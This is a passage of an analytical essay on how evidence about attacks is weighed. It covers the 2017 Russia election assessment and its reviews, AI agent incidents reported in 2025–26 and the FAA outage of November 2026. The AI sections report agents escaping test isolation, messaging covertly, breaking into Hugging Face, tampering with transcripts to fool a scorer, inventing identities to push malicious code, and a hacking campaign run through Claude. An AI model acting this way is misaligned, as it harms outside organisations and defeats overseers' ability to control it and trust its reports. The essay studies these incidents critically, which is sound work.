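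The assessment defined high confidence as generally requiring good information from multiple sources, so the reviewers had a strong case that the CIA and FBI had overstated theirs. They also found that the assessment left out credible reports suggesting Putin was more ambivalent about who won. Its authors had less than a week to write the draft, and two senior CIA managers responsible for Russia wanted the disputed judgement removed. The reviewers still considered the overall assessment defensible. They counted 173 intelligence reports among its sources and did not say the judgement about helping Trump was false. DiResta makes a similar distinction in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’* (2025), accusing Ratcliffe of encouraging people to rewrite history on the basis of a review that questioned one confidence level.

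The reviewers were harsher about the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia by a former British intelligence officer. CIA analysts opposed including it, but the FBI's leaders insisted, and John Brennan, then CIA director, supported the FBI. The agencies put a two-page summary in an annex to the most secret version of their assessment and stated that they had not used the dossier to reach their conclusions. But the main text cited the annex as its fourth point in support of the judgement that Putin aspired to help Trump. The reviewers thought this gave unsubstantiated claims the status of evidence.

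### One ambiguous sentence

The House Republicans' report went further than the CIA review, challenging both the claim that Putin had "developed a clear preference" for Trump and the claim that he aspired to help him. Gabbard presented this as proof of a "treasonous conspiracy". Her list of key findings left out the report's first, quoted in emptywheel's *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* (2025), that "the bulk" of the assessment's judgements were sound. In a passage quoted in The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Posts Deranged Infographic to ‘Prove’ Obama Claims*, the House Republicans also accept that Putin ordered influence operations, "notably by leaking politically sensitive emails obtained from computer intrusions".

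According to emptywheel, the House staff found nothing remarkable in 12 of the 15 reports behind the disputed judgement, and objected to the other three. The most important of these came from a human source. CBS News' *Gabbard releases more Russia documents, prompting concerns over intelligence sources* quotes the disputed sentence, which says that Putin decided to leak the DNC emails after coming to believe that Clinton was more likely to win. The sentence describes Trump as the candidate "whose victory Putin was counting on". A senior CIA officer said that "five people read it five ways".

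In *Tulsi Gabbard and John Ratcliffe Reveal Putin “Was Counting on” a Trump Win*, emptywheel reports that the House staff suggested the quoted phrase could also mean that Putin merely expected Trump to win, or that he was counting on Trump's victory at the Republican convention. The source was well established but had learned this information second-hand, and the CIA could not get the phrase clarified. The staff also complained that the assessment had not mentioned the source's bias against Trump.

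The first alternative is hard to reconcile with the rest of the sentence, because Putin is unlikely to have expected Trump to win while thinking Clinton had better odds. The CIA's reviewers reexamined the underlying intelligence and decided that the original interpretation fitted it best. The House staff were still right that one second-hand phrase is weak support for high confidence. But according to the same sentence, Putin himself decided to leak the emails, and the public had not seen that kind of direct evidence in January 2017. People who cite the sentence to question his motive can't easily ignore its account of the leak.

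The House staff also argued that if Putin had wanted Trump to win, he would have released the most damaging material about Clinton before the election. They thought he was saving it to weaken her presidency. The argument is reasonable but not strong, because Putin might have doubted the material's accuracy or wanted to protect the spies who obtained it. According to emptywheel, a persistent critic of Trump, the FBI had concluded years earlier that some of these Russian intelligence reports were false.

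Her main objection is that the staff considered only what the agencies knew by 29 December 2016. This left out a June 2016 email, made public in July 2017, that offered Trump's eldest son damaging information about Clinton as part of the Russian government's "support for Mr. Trump". The email came from an intermediary, so it is only weak evidence of what Putin wanted. The agencies' judgement could have been correct even if it was overconfident in 2017. The House staff mainly asked whether the agencies had enough evidence when they wrote it, while the Senate asked what Russia had actually wanted.

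### What Gabbard claimed, and how the accused replied

Gabbard's release of 18 July relied heavily on documents about a different kind of attack. She quoted December 2016 talking points saying that foreign adversaries had not used "cyberattacks on election infrastructure" to alter the outcome, and argued that the January assessment contradicted such findings. But the assessment never claimed that Russia had changed votes, as *Gabbard’s Misleading ‘Coup’ Claim* (2025) points out. Even The Washington Times (2025), which calls the affair a "Russia hoax", found one of her conclusions misleading.

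One document in the release, an assessment from September 2016, did bear on the leak. In it, the FBI and the NSA had low confidence that Russia was behind the publication of the stolen files, because they lacked the technical details to connect the two. This helps explain why officials wrote in October that the leaks were merely "consistent with" Russian methods. It does not show that the later finding was false, since the agencies could have learned more by January, and prosecutors described much more evidence in 2018. But the public did not know in 2016 that two of the main agencies had these doubts.

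The emails released in August show pressure to agree. Mike Rogers, then head of the NSA, wrote that his analysts were not "fully comfortable" with the time they had. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called the work a "team sport" and wrote, "that's OUR story, and we're stickin' to it". His words look bad, and Rogers's complaint was fair. Despite the pressure, the NSA kept its lower confidence rating.

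Brennan and Clapper replied in The New York Times on 30 July. Fox News' *Trump slams Brennan and Comey as they may face criminal charges* quotes them calling the conspiracy charge "patently false" and saying that several long reviews had validated the assessment. Patrick Rodenbush, a spokesman for Obama, said nothing in the first release undercut the conclusion that Russia tried to influence the election but did not change votes. Both replies are sound on the intrusion and the leak, but they don't answer the criticism of the confidence rating.

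The assessment's defenders overstated their case on the dossier. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) says that the dossier played no role in the assessment's conclusions and cites the CIA review as confirmation. The review says that the agencies denied using the dossier to reach their conclusions, but it also criticises them for citing it in support of one. Gabbard's claim that the assessment was based on the dossier is even less accurate, because the assessment's authors had largely agreed the draft before they first learned of the dossier on 20 December.

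### Who decides what comes out

Officials who control classified material can choose which parts of it the public sees, and they have done so in ways that both favored and undercut this assessment. In January 2017 they published the NSA's lower confidence but not the reason for it. In 2018 they kept the House Republicans' objections secret. In 2025 a new administration published the objections, with a summary that omitted how much of the assessment the Republicans accepted.

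How much the public learned about the disputed sentence on Putin depended on which official was in charge. The CIA under Ratcliffe published a review that discussed the sentence without revealing its wording. Within weeks, Gabbard published the wording and much of the discussion of the source's access. An ODNI official told CBS News that Trump did not have to consult the agencies about redacting sensitive content because he had the authority to declassify it. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the release endangered some of the most sensitive American sources in Russia. If he was right, the earlier secrecy had a legitimate purpose, even though it also hid a weakness in the case.

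House Republican staff with security clearances spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its source reports, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025). But they saw only the raw reports that the director of national intelligence said the assessment's authors had cited, and could not search for others. This weakens their claim that no intelligence showed Putin ordering operations to elect Trump.

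### The investigation of John Brennan

The dispute over the assessment then led to a criminal investigation of Brennan. In October 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked the Justice Department to prosecute him, alleging that he had lied to the committee in 2023 about the dossier, which Brennan denies. That December, Brennan's lawyer disclosed that prosecutors had told Brennan he was a target. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the FBI planned to question about half a dozen witnesses, and that a case brought in Florida might fail because Brennan had testified in Washington.

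That month a senior prosecutor, Maria Medetis Long, left the case after questioning whether it was legally viable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Witnesses subpoenaed to testify before D.C. grand jury in John Brennan investigation* (2026), the department brought in Joseph diGenova, who had supported Trump's legal efforts to overturn the 2020 election, and summoned witnesses before a Washington grand jury.

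A second investigation, in Florida, is broader. ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors are examining whether former intelligence and law enforcement officials conspired against Trump. Most federal crimes must be charged within five years, so prosecutors would probably need to connect the events of 2016 with something more recent. The grand jury summoned Brennan to appear on 15 October 2026. Deese's *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases* (2026) reports that in mid-September Brennan's lawyers expected charges in both investigations.

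A trial over Brennan's testimony would test what he said about the dossier, not whether the GRU hacked the Democrats. It could bring more of the secret record into court, under the procedures for classified evidence used in the Concord case, but the government would still have considerable influence over what the public saw. In March 2026 the House Intelligence Committee voted to send prosecutors transcripts related to Brennan, and Mint's *Former CIA Director John Brennan faces DOJ scrutiny* reported that they would remain classified.

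## AI incidents reported by their developers, November 2025 to October 2026

Officials held most of the evidence about the 2016 election and decided when to release it. When an AI model breaks into a computer, the company that runs the model usually has the best evidence. If the model is working as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, the company can keep a transcript of the agent's messages, reasoning text and actions. Investigators rarely get such a complete record of a human hacker. But the company also decides who may read the transcripts, and in several incidents in 2026 its own agent had caused the damage.

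*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) separates two findings that reports of such incidents often combine. Actor attribution establishes that an AI agent performed the actions and identifies which one. Causal explanation covers why it did so, for example because of a faulty test, an instruction, or a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend). Lemieux and Abouzeid had high confidence in the actor for most of the incidents they examined. They had high confidence in the cause only once, for an academic experiment in which pricing agents learned to keep prices high. In state hacking, the motive tends to be easier to infer than the actor. Russia's possible motives for attacking Ukraine were apparent before prosecutors charged GRU officers with writing NotPetya.

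### The Chinese campaign that used Claude

On 13 November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers, whom it named GTG-1002, had used its model, Claude, to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed the operation in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it and banning accounts. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. They had told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

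Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work on its own. It based this on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain what it had counted as work. In one of its two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was at most about 14 per cent, which roughly fits the company's estimate. But time is a poor measure of the human role, because people chose the targets, approved the break-ins and decided what to steal.

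The company could see how the hackers used Claude, so it was well placed to know what Claude had done. Its accusation that China sponsored them needed other evidence, and the company published almost none. The full report contains no victims' names, internet addresses, file fingerprints or transcripts. It states Chinese sponsorship as fact, without a confidence level, although the company's shorter announcement claimed high confidence. CrowdStrike had published some technical indicators when it accused Russia in 2016.

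Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised the lack of indicators of compromise. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models, so it also had an interest in the argument.

The researchers' complaint about missing indicators was fair, though the indicators might have proved less than they hoped. Anthropic said the hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Many legitimate security tests would leave the same traces, much as the government's Russian indicators matched harmless traffic in Vermont. Records of who had opened the accounts, and from where, would have been more useful.

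Anthropic wrote that it had notified the authorities and shared information with industry partners and, where appropriate, with the victims. Some outsiders may therefore have been able to check parts of its account, but the public does not know what they concluded. The company corrected one error the day after its announcement, changing thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

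Part of the report resembles advertising, especially the argument that the abilities the hackers exploited also make Claude crucial for defence. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. Anthropic would probably have left that out if it had only wanted to advertise how capable Claude was.

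### How OpenAI identified its own agents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed an intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system that had run the whole attack. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from, but it did not yet know whose system it was or which model had powered the agents. It could not tell whether somebody had tricked a commercial model or used a freely available one. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still identified the attacker only as an AI agent.

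OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the company's own research systems on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

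These matches are much better evidence than a resemblance between two pieces of malware. The two companies had investigated separately, so a forger would have needed to plant consistent traces in both networks. Russia and North Korea had denied responsibility for the attacks attributed to them, but OpenAI accepted blame, and it had little reason to do so for a break-in that someone else had committed.

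The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other and from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. The agents found a way to exchange messages, got online, and used credentials that other people had left publicly exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company learned of the break-in only a week later.

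*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said Astra, its next major model, was not involved. OpenAI's technical report describes a separate episode on 19 July, in which agents running on another internal model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. That model came from the same family as Astra but had different later training. The statement about Astra may be true, but readers could easily take it to cover more than it does.

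### The review by METR and Redwood

Fortune (2026) reported that by late July, security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to share more information. On 29 July the company agreed to an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not try to confirm it.

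Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about the data and run more experiments, and then to fill gaps they had pointed out. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

On the first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. To check whether these were enough, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had sent them. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity,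 although parts of many transcripts were missing. The House Republican staff who reviewed the 2017 assessment had no comparable way to find out what they were missing.

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. All or nearly all had started with an ExploitGym task, and their instructions allowed only one way of solving it. Forlini had criticised OpenAI for not publishing the prompt, and the reviewers' description of it partly answers that criticism. Their account also makes it unlikely that an employee ordered the attack, since the agents' further instructions came from other agents.

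The review had serious limits, most of which METR disclosed. OpenAI chose the dates to investigate and could remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. METR wrote that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stood by its findings but admitted that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting choices. The reviewers did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusion went or how training had produced the behaviour.

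They also had too much text to read themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. Its summaries contained mistakes and sometimes made an agent's conduct sound more innocent than it was. One did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

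Some agents had also tampered with the transcripts, so these were not wholly reliable either. In about 7 per cent, the transcript shows the agent running a different command from the one it actually ran. The examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better forgeries. Unlike the forgers of Olympic Destroyer, these agents seem to have been trying to fool a machine, since their reasoning text mentioned only the automated program they expected to score their work. Greenblatt (2026), the reviewer from Redwood, wrote in a summary under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

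OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike to check its key findings. As in the DNC case, CrowdStrike was working for the organisation whose account it was supporting. METR's work is stronger corroboration because it published its methods and doubts, but METR too relied on records that OpenAI had collected.

### The dispute over why they did it

By August nobody involved disputed whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, but accounts of why the agents did it differed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. Hugging Face's forensic investigators reached a similar view. But METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task, having worked it out within hours of starting the message board. Their reasoning text shows that they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained this way, although it did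 not check for them. The reason they most often gave for joining the attack was to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it.

METR's explanation is better supported, because Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its systems but did not have their full transcripts. OpenAI's August report contains elements of both accounts. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that a later edit to the published record replaced strong wording about answer keys with a more cautious statement about apparent connections. Its argument that a dated correction is better than a silent one is sound, because dates let readers see what each company knew and when.

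Even a complete transcript does not establish what caused an incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat an agent's reasoning text as an account of its conduct, as a sociologist would treat a person's excuse, because experiments have shown that such text can misrepresent what produced a model's answer. They rate confidence in the cause of the Hugging Face intrusion as medium and contested.

The desire to fool a scoring program also explains only the agents' immediate purpose, not why they would attack another company for a test result. Impossible tasks were probably part of the reason. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken into by the permitted method, and OpenAI reported that 93 per cent of the discussion on the board concerned the 22 per cent of tasks that no model had solved. OpenAI had also trained the research model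 to be highly persistent. In a statement issued with its technical report, OpenAI called the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. METR could not take the obvious next step of changing the tasks or the instructions and running the same model again, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic could run such experiments on its own models, and its explanation changed. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test sessions. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Some models wrote that they were in a simulation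 and carried on.

The company relied partly on those statements to explain what happened. In a passage that Lemieux and Abouzeid quote, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. On this account, the models acted as anyone might in an exercise they thought was fake.

In September Anthropic judged that the models' reasoning about the simulation had been biased, and that they had interpreted the evidence selectively, in a way that justified continuing. It also found the models willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow goal. Experiments gave some support for this change in its assessment. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly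 less often when researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised.

When Anthropic repeated the tests, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 per cent of runs and newer models in about 30 per cent. The difference suggests that the faulty configuration was not the whole explanation, although newer models might also be better at recognising a repeated test. In the original incidents, one internal research model had stopped once it recognised a real company. Prosecutors cannot run a similar test on human suspects, for example to see how the officers of Unit 74455 would have acted in 2017 if one of their orders had been different.

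As Lemieux and Abouzeid point out, Anthropic attributed the actions to Claude models in both accounts but changed its explanation. In July it mostly blamed the way the test was run, while in September it placed more of the fault in the models. The revision is more believable because it was not in the company's interest, though Anthropic still chose and interpreted the experiments.

The September account also included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had missed it because the company had left some sessions out of the search. Raftari reasonably concludes that a clean review means little unless the company can show that it searched everything. Anthropic engaged METR to investigate independently, and METR had not finished when Lemieux and Abouzeid completed their paper.

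### The AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, ran 122 hacking tests between 25 and 28 July, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters for hacking requests switched off. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two across its 35 runs.

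In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The damage was limited because a maintainer was cautious and refused the code, not because of a technical barrier.

Mistakes in some of the Institute's prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The Institute concluded that these mistakes "do not fully explain the behaviors", because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. It also acknowledged that it had not specifically told the agent in the most serious case to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. That agent invented people to get its code accepted, which most employees would know not to do, but a missing prohibition is still a simpler explanation than a hidden aim. The Institute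 wrote that the agent acted to complete its task.

This was better evidence than a developer's report in two respects. The Institute had no model to sell, and it published the number of runs, so readers can calculate that about 8 per cent of them contained an unsanctioned action. The companies mostly did not say how many comparable runs had gone well. However, the Institute had designed the tests, so it had its own conduct to defend. It also warned that its conditions did not reflect how the public uses these models, so the 8 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate the risk in ordinary use.

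### What the doubters get right

Like Norse and Taia in the Sony dispute, AI companies have something to sell. They benefit from stories that make their models sound powerful, and a story about a model acting alone may also distract from the people who ran a careless test. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they apply to some incidents more than others.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI did and reported it to law enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with a hoax. OpenAI's account also makes the company look bad. Its staff saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, after another alert, staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. METR's review gave outsiders good reason to believe that the agents had acted much as OpenAI claimed. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002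 has less support, because it names no victim who could confirm it and describes no outside review of the transcripts.

Badly configured tests partly explain the incidents. Raftari distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which defeated a barrier, from Anthropic's, which found an open connection where the barrier should have been. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the OpenAI case as a reminder of old advice to isolate risky code and protect credentials, and describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as the new elements. This describes the break-in well, but a missing barrier explains only how an agent could reach a real company. Opus 4.7's reasoning text correctly identified its target as real, then treated the ability to reach it as permission to attack. The Institute's runs with correct prompts are further evidence that configuration was not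 the only cause.

Doubters have a stronger case against the claim that these incidents show AI systems escaping human control in general. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The main weakness of the evidence was that the experiments were artificial. The incidents of 2026 partly answer that objection because they affected real systems. However, most occurred in tests with safeguards switched off, and the agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a better score.

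The public record also depends heavily on what companies decide to disclose. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three real organisations during a test in May. Raftari, relying on press reports, writes that Google did not announce this earlier because it judged the organisations had suffered no damage. Google said the model stopped in all three cases, but Raftari found no technical report that would let anyone check this.

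Outsiders can occasionally find incidents themselves. The research group Transluce used public records from a web-scanning site to identify three occasions when agents probed public data providers for weaknesses after ordinary requests failed. It connected two of these to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. In another case, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. An anonymous operator later came forward, and Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence that the agent acted by itself. Without a company's transcripts, it can be hard to tell whether an agent did so.

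METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand transcripts within weeks, so an investigator of AI incidents may find it easier to get started than the proposed international bodies on cyberattacks would, at least while companies find it useful to cooperate.

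As with the Democratic emails, a poll about these incidents would need several questions. A person may accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but reject OpenAI's explanation, or trust METR's figures without trusting OpenAI. A single question about trust in AI companies would not be enough, because Hugging Face's evidence did not depend on OpenAI's honesty.

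## Government statements on AI-driven attacks in late 2026, and a worked case

Until the autumn of 2026, most public evidence about AI incidents came from the companies that ran or tested the models. American officials then made claims of their own. On 13 November the FBI warned that hackers were using AI agents to break into organisations around the world. On the same day a communications failure stopped flights across the United States. Officials spent the next few weeks denying that hackers or AI had caused it, while also having to persuade the public that AI-driven attacks were common.

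### The alerts about ARTEX

The FBI's warning concerned ARTEX, a free program in which the user describes a goal in ordinary language and AI agents carry out the intrusion. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer called "Autumn-27" released it in July for authorised security tests and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies continued to circulate. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The program has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The attackers whose panels investigators analysed mostly used cheap DeepSeek models.

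The alert was much more useful than GRIZZLY STEPPE. It described what the attackers did at each stage of an intrusion and gave numbered sources for most of its figures. It identified campaigns, including one against South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

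The FBI attributed these attacks only to "a variety of malicious cyber actors". This was sensible because anyone can download ARTEX, so finding it on a network does no more to identify the culprit than finding Mimikatz would. ARTEX's developer is reportedly Chinese, but that doesn't make the hackers Chinese, just as the use of a leaked NSA exploit didn't make NotPetya an American attack. Some of the behaviour described in the alert, such as looking up a victim's location on a public website, would also match harmless software. The alert's phrase "super intelligence (SI) agents" was unhelpful because it could lead readers to imagine something far more exotic than a cheap commercial model connected to hacking tools.

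On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, issued a short advisory on ARTEX and similar tools. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) quotes the agency as saying it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. A total probably wouldn't help a hacker, and without one readers can't tell whether "numerous" means a dozen or several hundred. Companies that investigate breaches told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. That fits CISA's warning but doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

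Companies were more willing than the FBI to say who was using the tools. Microsoft said it had evidence that Chinese state-backed groups were using ARTEX, and Amazon said Chinese hackers had used a similar tool, Cairn, against universities in Asia. Attribution may become harder. CISA says the tools speed up hackers' existing tactics without changing them, so several groups running the same tool could leave much the same traces. AI agents can also run at any hour, so the timing of their activity doesn't reveal the hackers' working hours, which prosecutors used as evidence against Chinese officers in 2014.

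On 24 November news emerged that hackers had got into an unclassified system that analysts at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to study open sources such as news reports and social media. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) relays a Nextgov report that the hackers are believed to have used ARTEX. It was unclear who they were, how they got in and what, if anything, they took. Officials reportedly said that classified systems were unaffected. The FBI's alert eleven days earlier makes the link to ARTEX plausible, but it is not evidence about this breach.

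The agencies had a good reason to say little, because disclosing their analysts' searches would have shown a foreign government which of its activities interested them. They also had an embarrassing failure of their own to explain, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed to their silence.

### The ground stop of 13 November

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. Airlines had cancelled nearly 20,000 flights by Monday morning.

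That evening Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said it appeared to be a mechanical failure. Rediff's *FAA Outage* (2026) reports his reasons, which were that nobody had claimed responsibility, there was "no chatter", and investigators had found no "footprints" of an intruder. The lack of a claim is weak evidence, because nobody claimed NotPetya either, and an AI agent acting by itself would have little reason to announce an attack. The lack of footprints is better evidence, but only once investigators have had time to look, and Mullin spoke on the day of the failure. He admitted that nothing was "completely certain right now".

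The next day Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), went further, saying the agency saw "zero evidence of anything nefarious and zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to The Tribune's *Don't believe so*. He promised to release the agency's analysis of the cause. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed the router or its installation but added "we're open", according to *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have* (Ma, 2026). The FBI was helping with the investigation. Officials were right to admit uncertainty, but readers who already suspected an attack could treat each qualification as a hint of one.

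A denial is in one respect harder to support than an accusation, because an attack that never happened leaves no malware to publish. The best evidence for a denial is a detailed account of what did happen, and this took more than two weeks to arrive. On 30 November L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's network, said that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. This caused a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. Hanson points out that the company did not identify the types of router or the manufacturer.

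Bedford gave more detail to a House subcommittee the following day. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes his account, which was based on a preliminary analysis. He said an L3Harris technician had tried and failed to install a new device in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician tried again on 13 November without realising that the fibre line had a fault, and "ultimately forced it through". The bad configuration then flooded the network through a backup copper line.

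The two accounts differ over who was to blame. L3Harris emphasized the routers' role and asked their manufacturer for a software change, while Bedford emphasized the work of L3Harris's technician. Neither blamed an attacker, even though L3Harris in particular might have welcomed that excuse, which is a good reason to believe the denial. Engineers could also test the explanation by connecting the same equipment to a faulty line. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that another router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned. This fits an equipment fault, though routers that somebody had tampered with might behave the same way.

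After the failure, Duffy nearly doubled his funding request to $50 billion, and President Trump said Congress now seemed "very receptive" to providing the money. Critics could point to this as a motive for officials to blame old equipment, but it is weak evidence of the true cause because a cyberattack on that equipment would have supported the request just as well.

### Who wanted an inquiry, and what people believed instead

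Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, wanted independent investigators to examine the ground stop, according to AND Magazine's *AI keeps crossing lines*. The 13 Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee also pressed officials to explain its cause. Erin Applebaum, a lawyer for passengers, warned that an organisation investigating itself was "a recipe for shortcuts". Some of Trump's allies were also dissatisfied. Karoline Leavitt, his former press secretary, said "transparency is key" in an interview quoted in Mint's *Cascade of outages triggers conspiracy theories—and finger-pointing*.

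Other failures in the same week made the official account harder to accept. Microsoft's email went down on 12 November, several banks had trouble on 16 November, and a classified communications system at the NSA went offline on 17 November. The explanations were a network upgrade, a software bug at Chase and "routine maintenance". There was also one confirmed cyberattack, on the software company Optimizely. Matthews (2026), in *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages*, reports that researchers found malicious code in scripts associated with 178 organisations. He also quotes the activist Laura Loomer, who wrote, without offering evidence, that this was "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" and that American leaders were lying.

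Stranger stories also spread. The broadcaster Alex Jones claimed that cyberattacks had forced Trump into hiding, part of a hoax that the Hindustan Times debunked in *Posts falsely claim Trump, top White House officials moved to bunker*. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) traces a rumour of a global blackout on 17 November to a routine test of the emergency alert system scheduled for that day. TikTok videos with the hashtag "cyberattack" received more than 14 million views in a week.

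These view counts don't show how many people believed the videos. In HeadTopics' *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracies* (2026), Joseph Uscinski, who studies conspiracy theories, warns against treating viral posts as evidence of a broad change in belief and says the average theory "dies on the vine".

The doubters included Rajiv Garg, a business professor at Emory University. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*, he acknowledged that he had seen no sign of a link, but thought so many failures in one week could hardly be a coincidence. His argument depends on how many large organisations have a serious outage in an ordinary week, and he did not give that figure. After flights stop nationwide, journalists also report bank outages that they might otherwise have ignored, so a cluster can appear in the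 news without a common cause.

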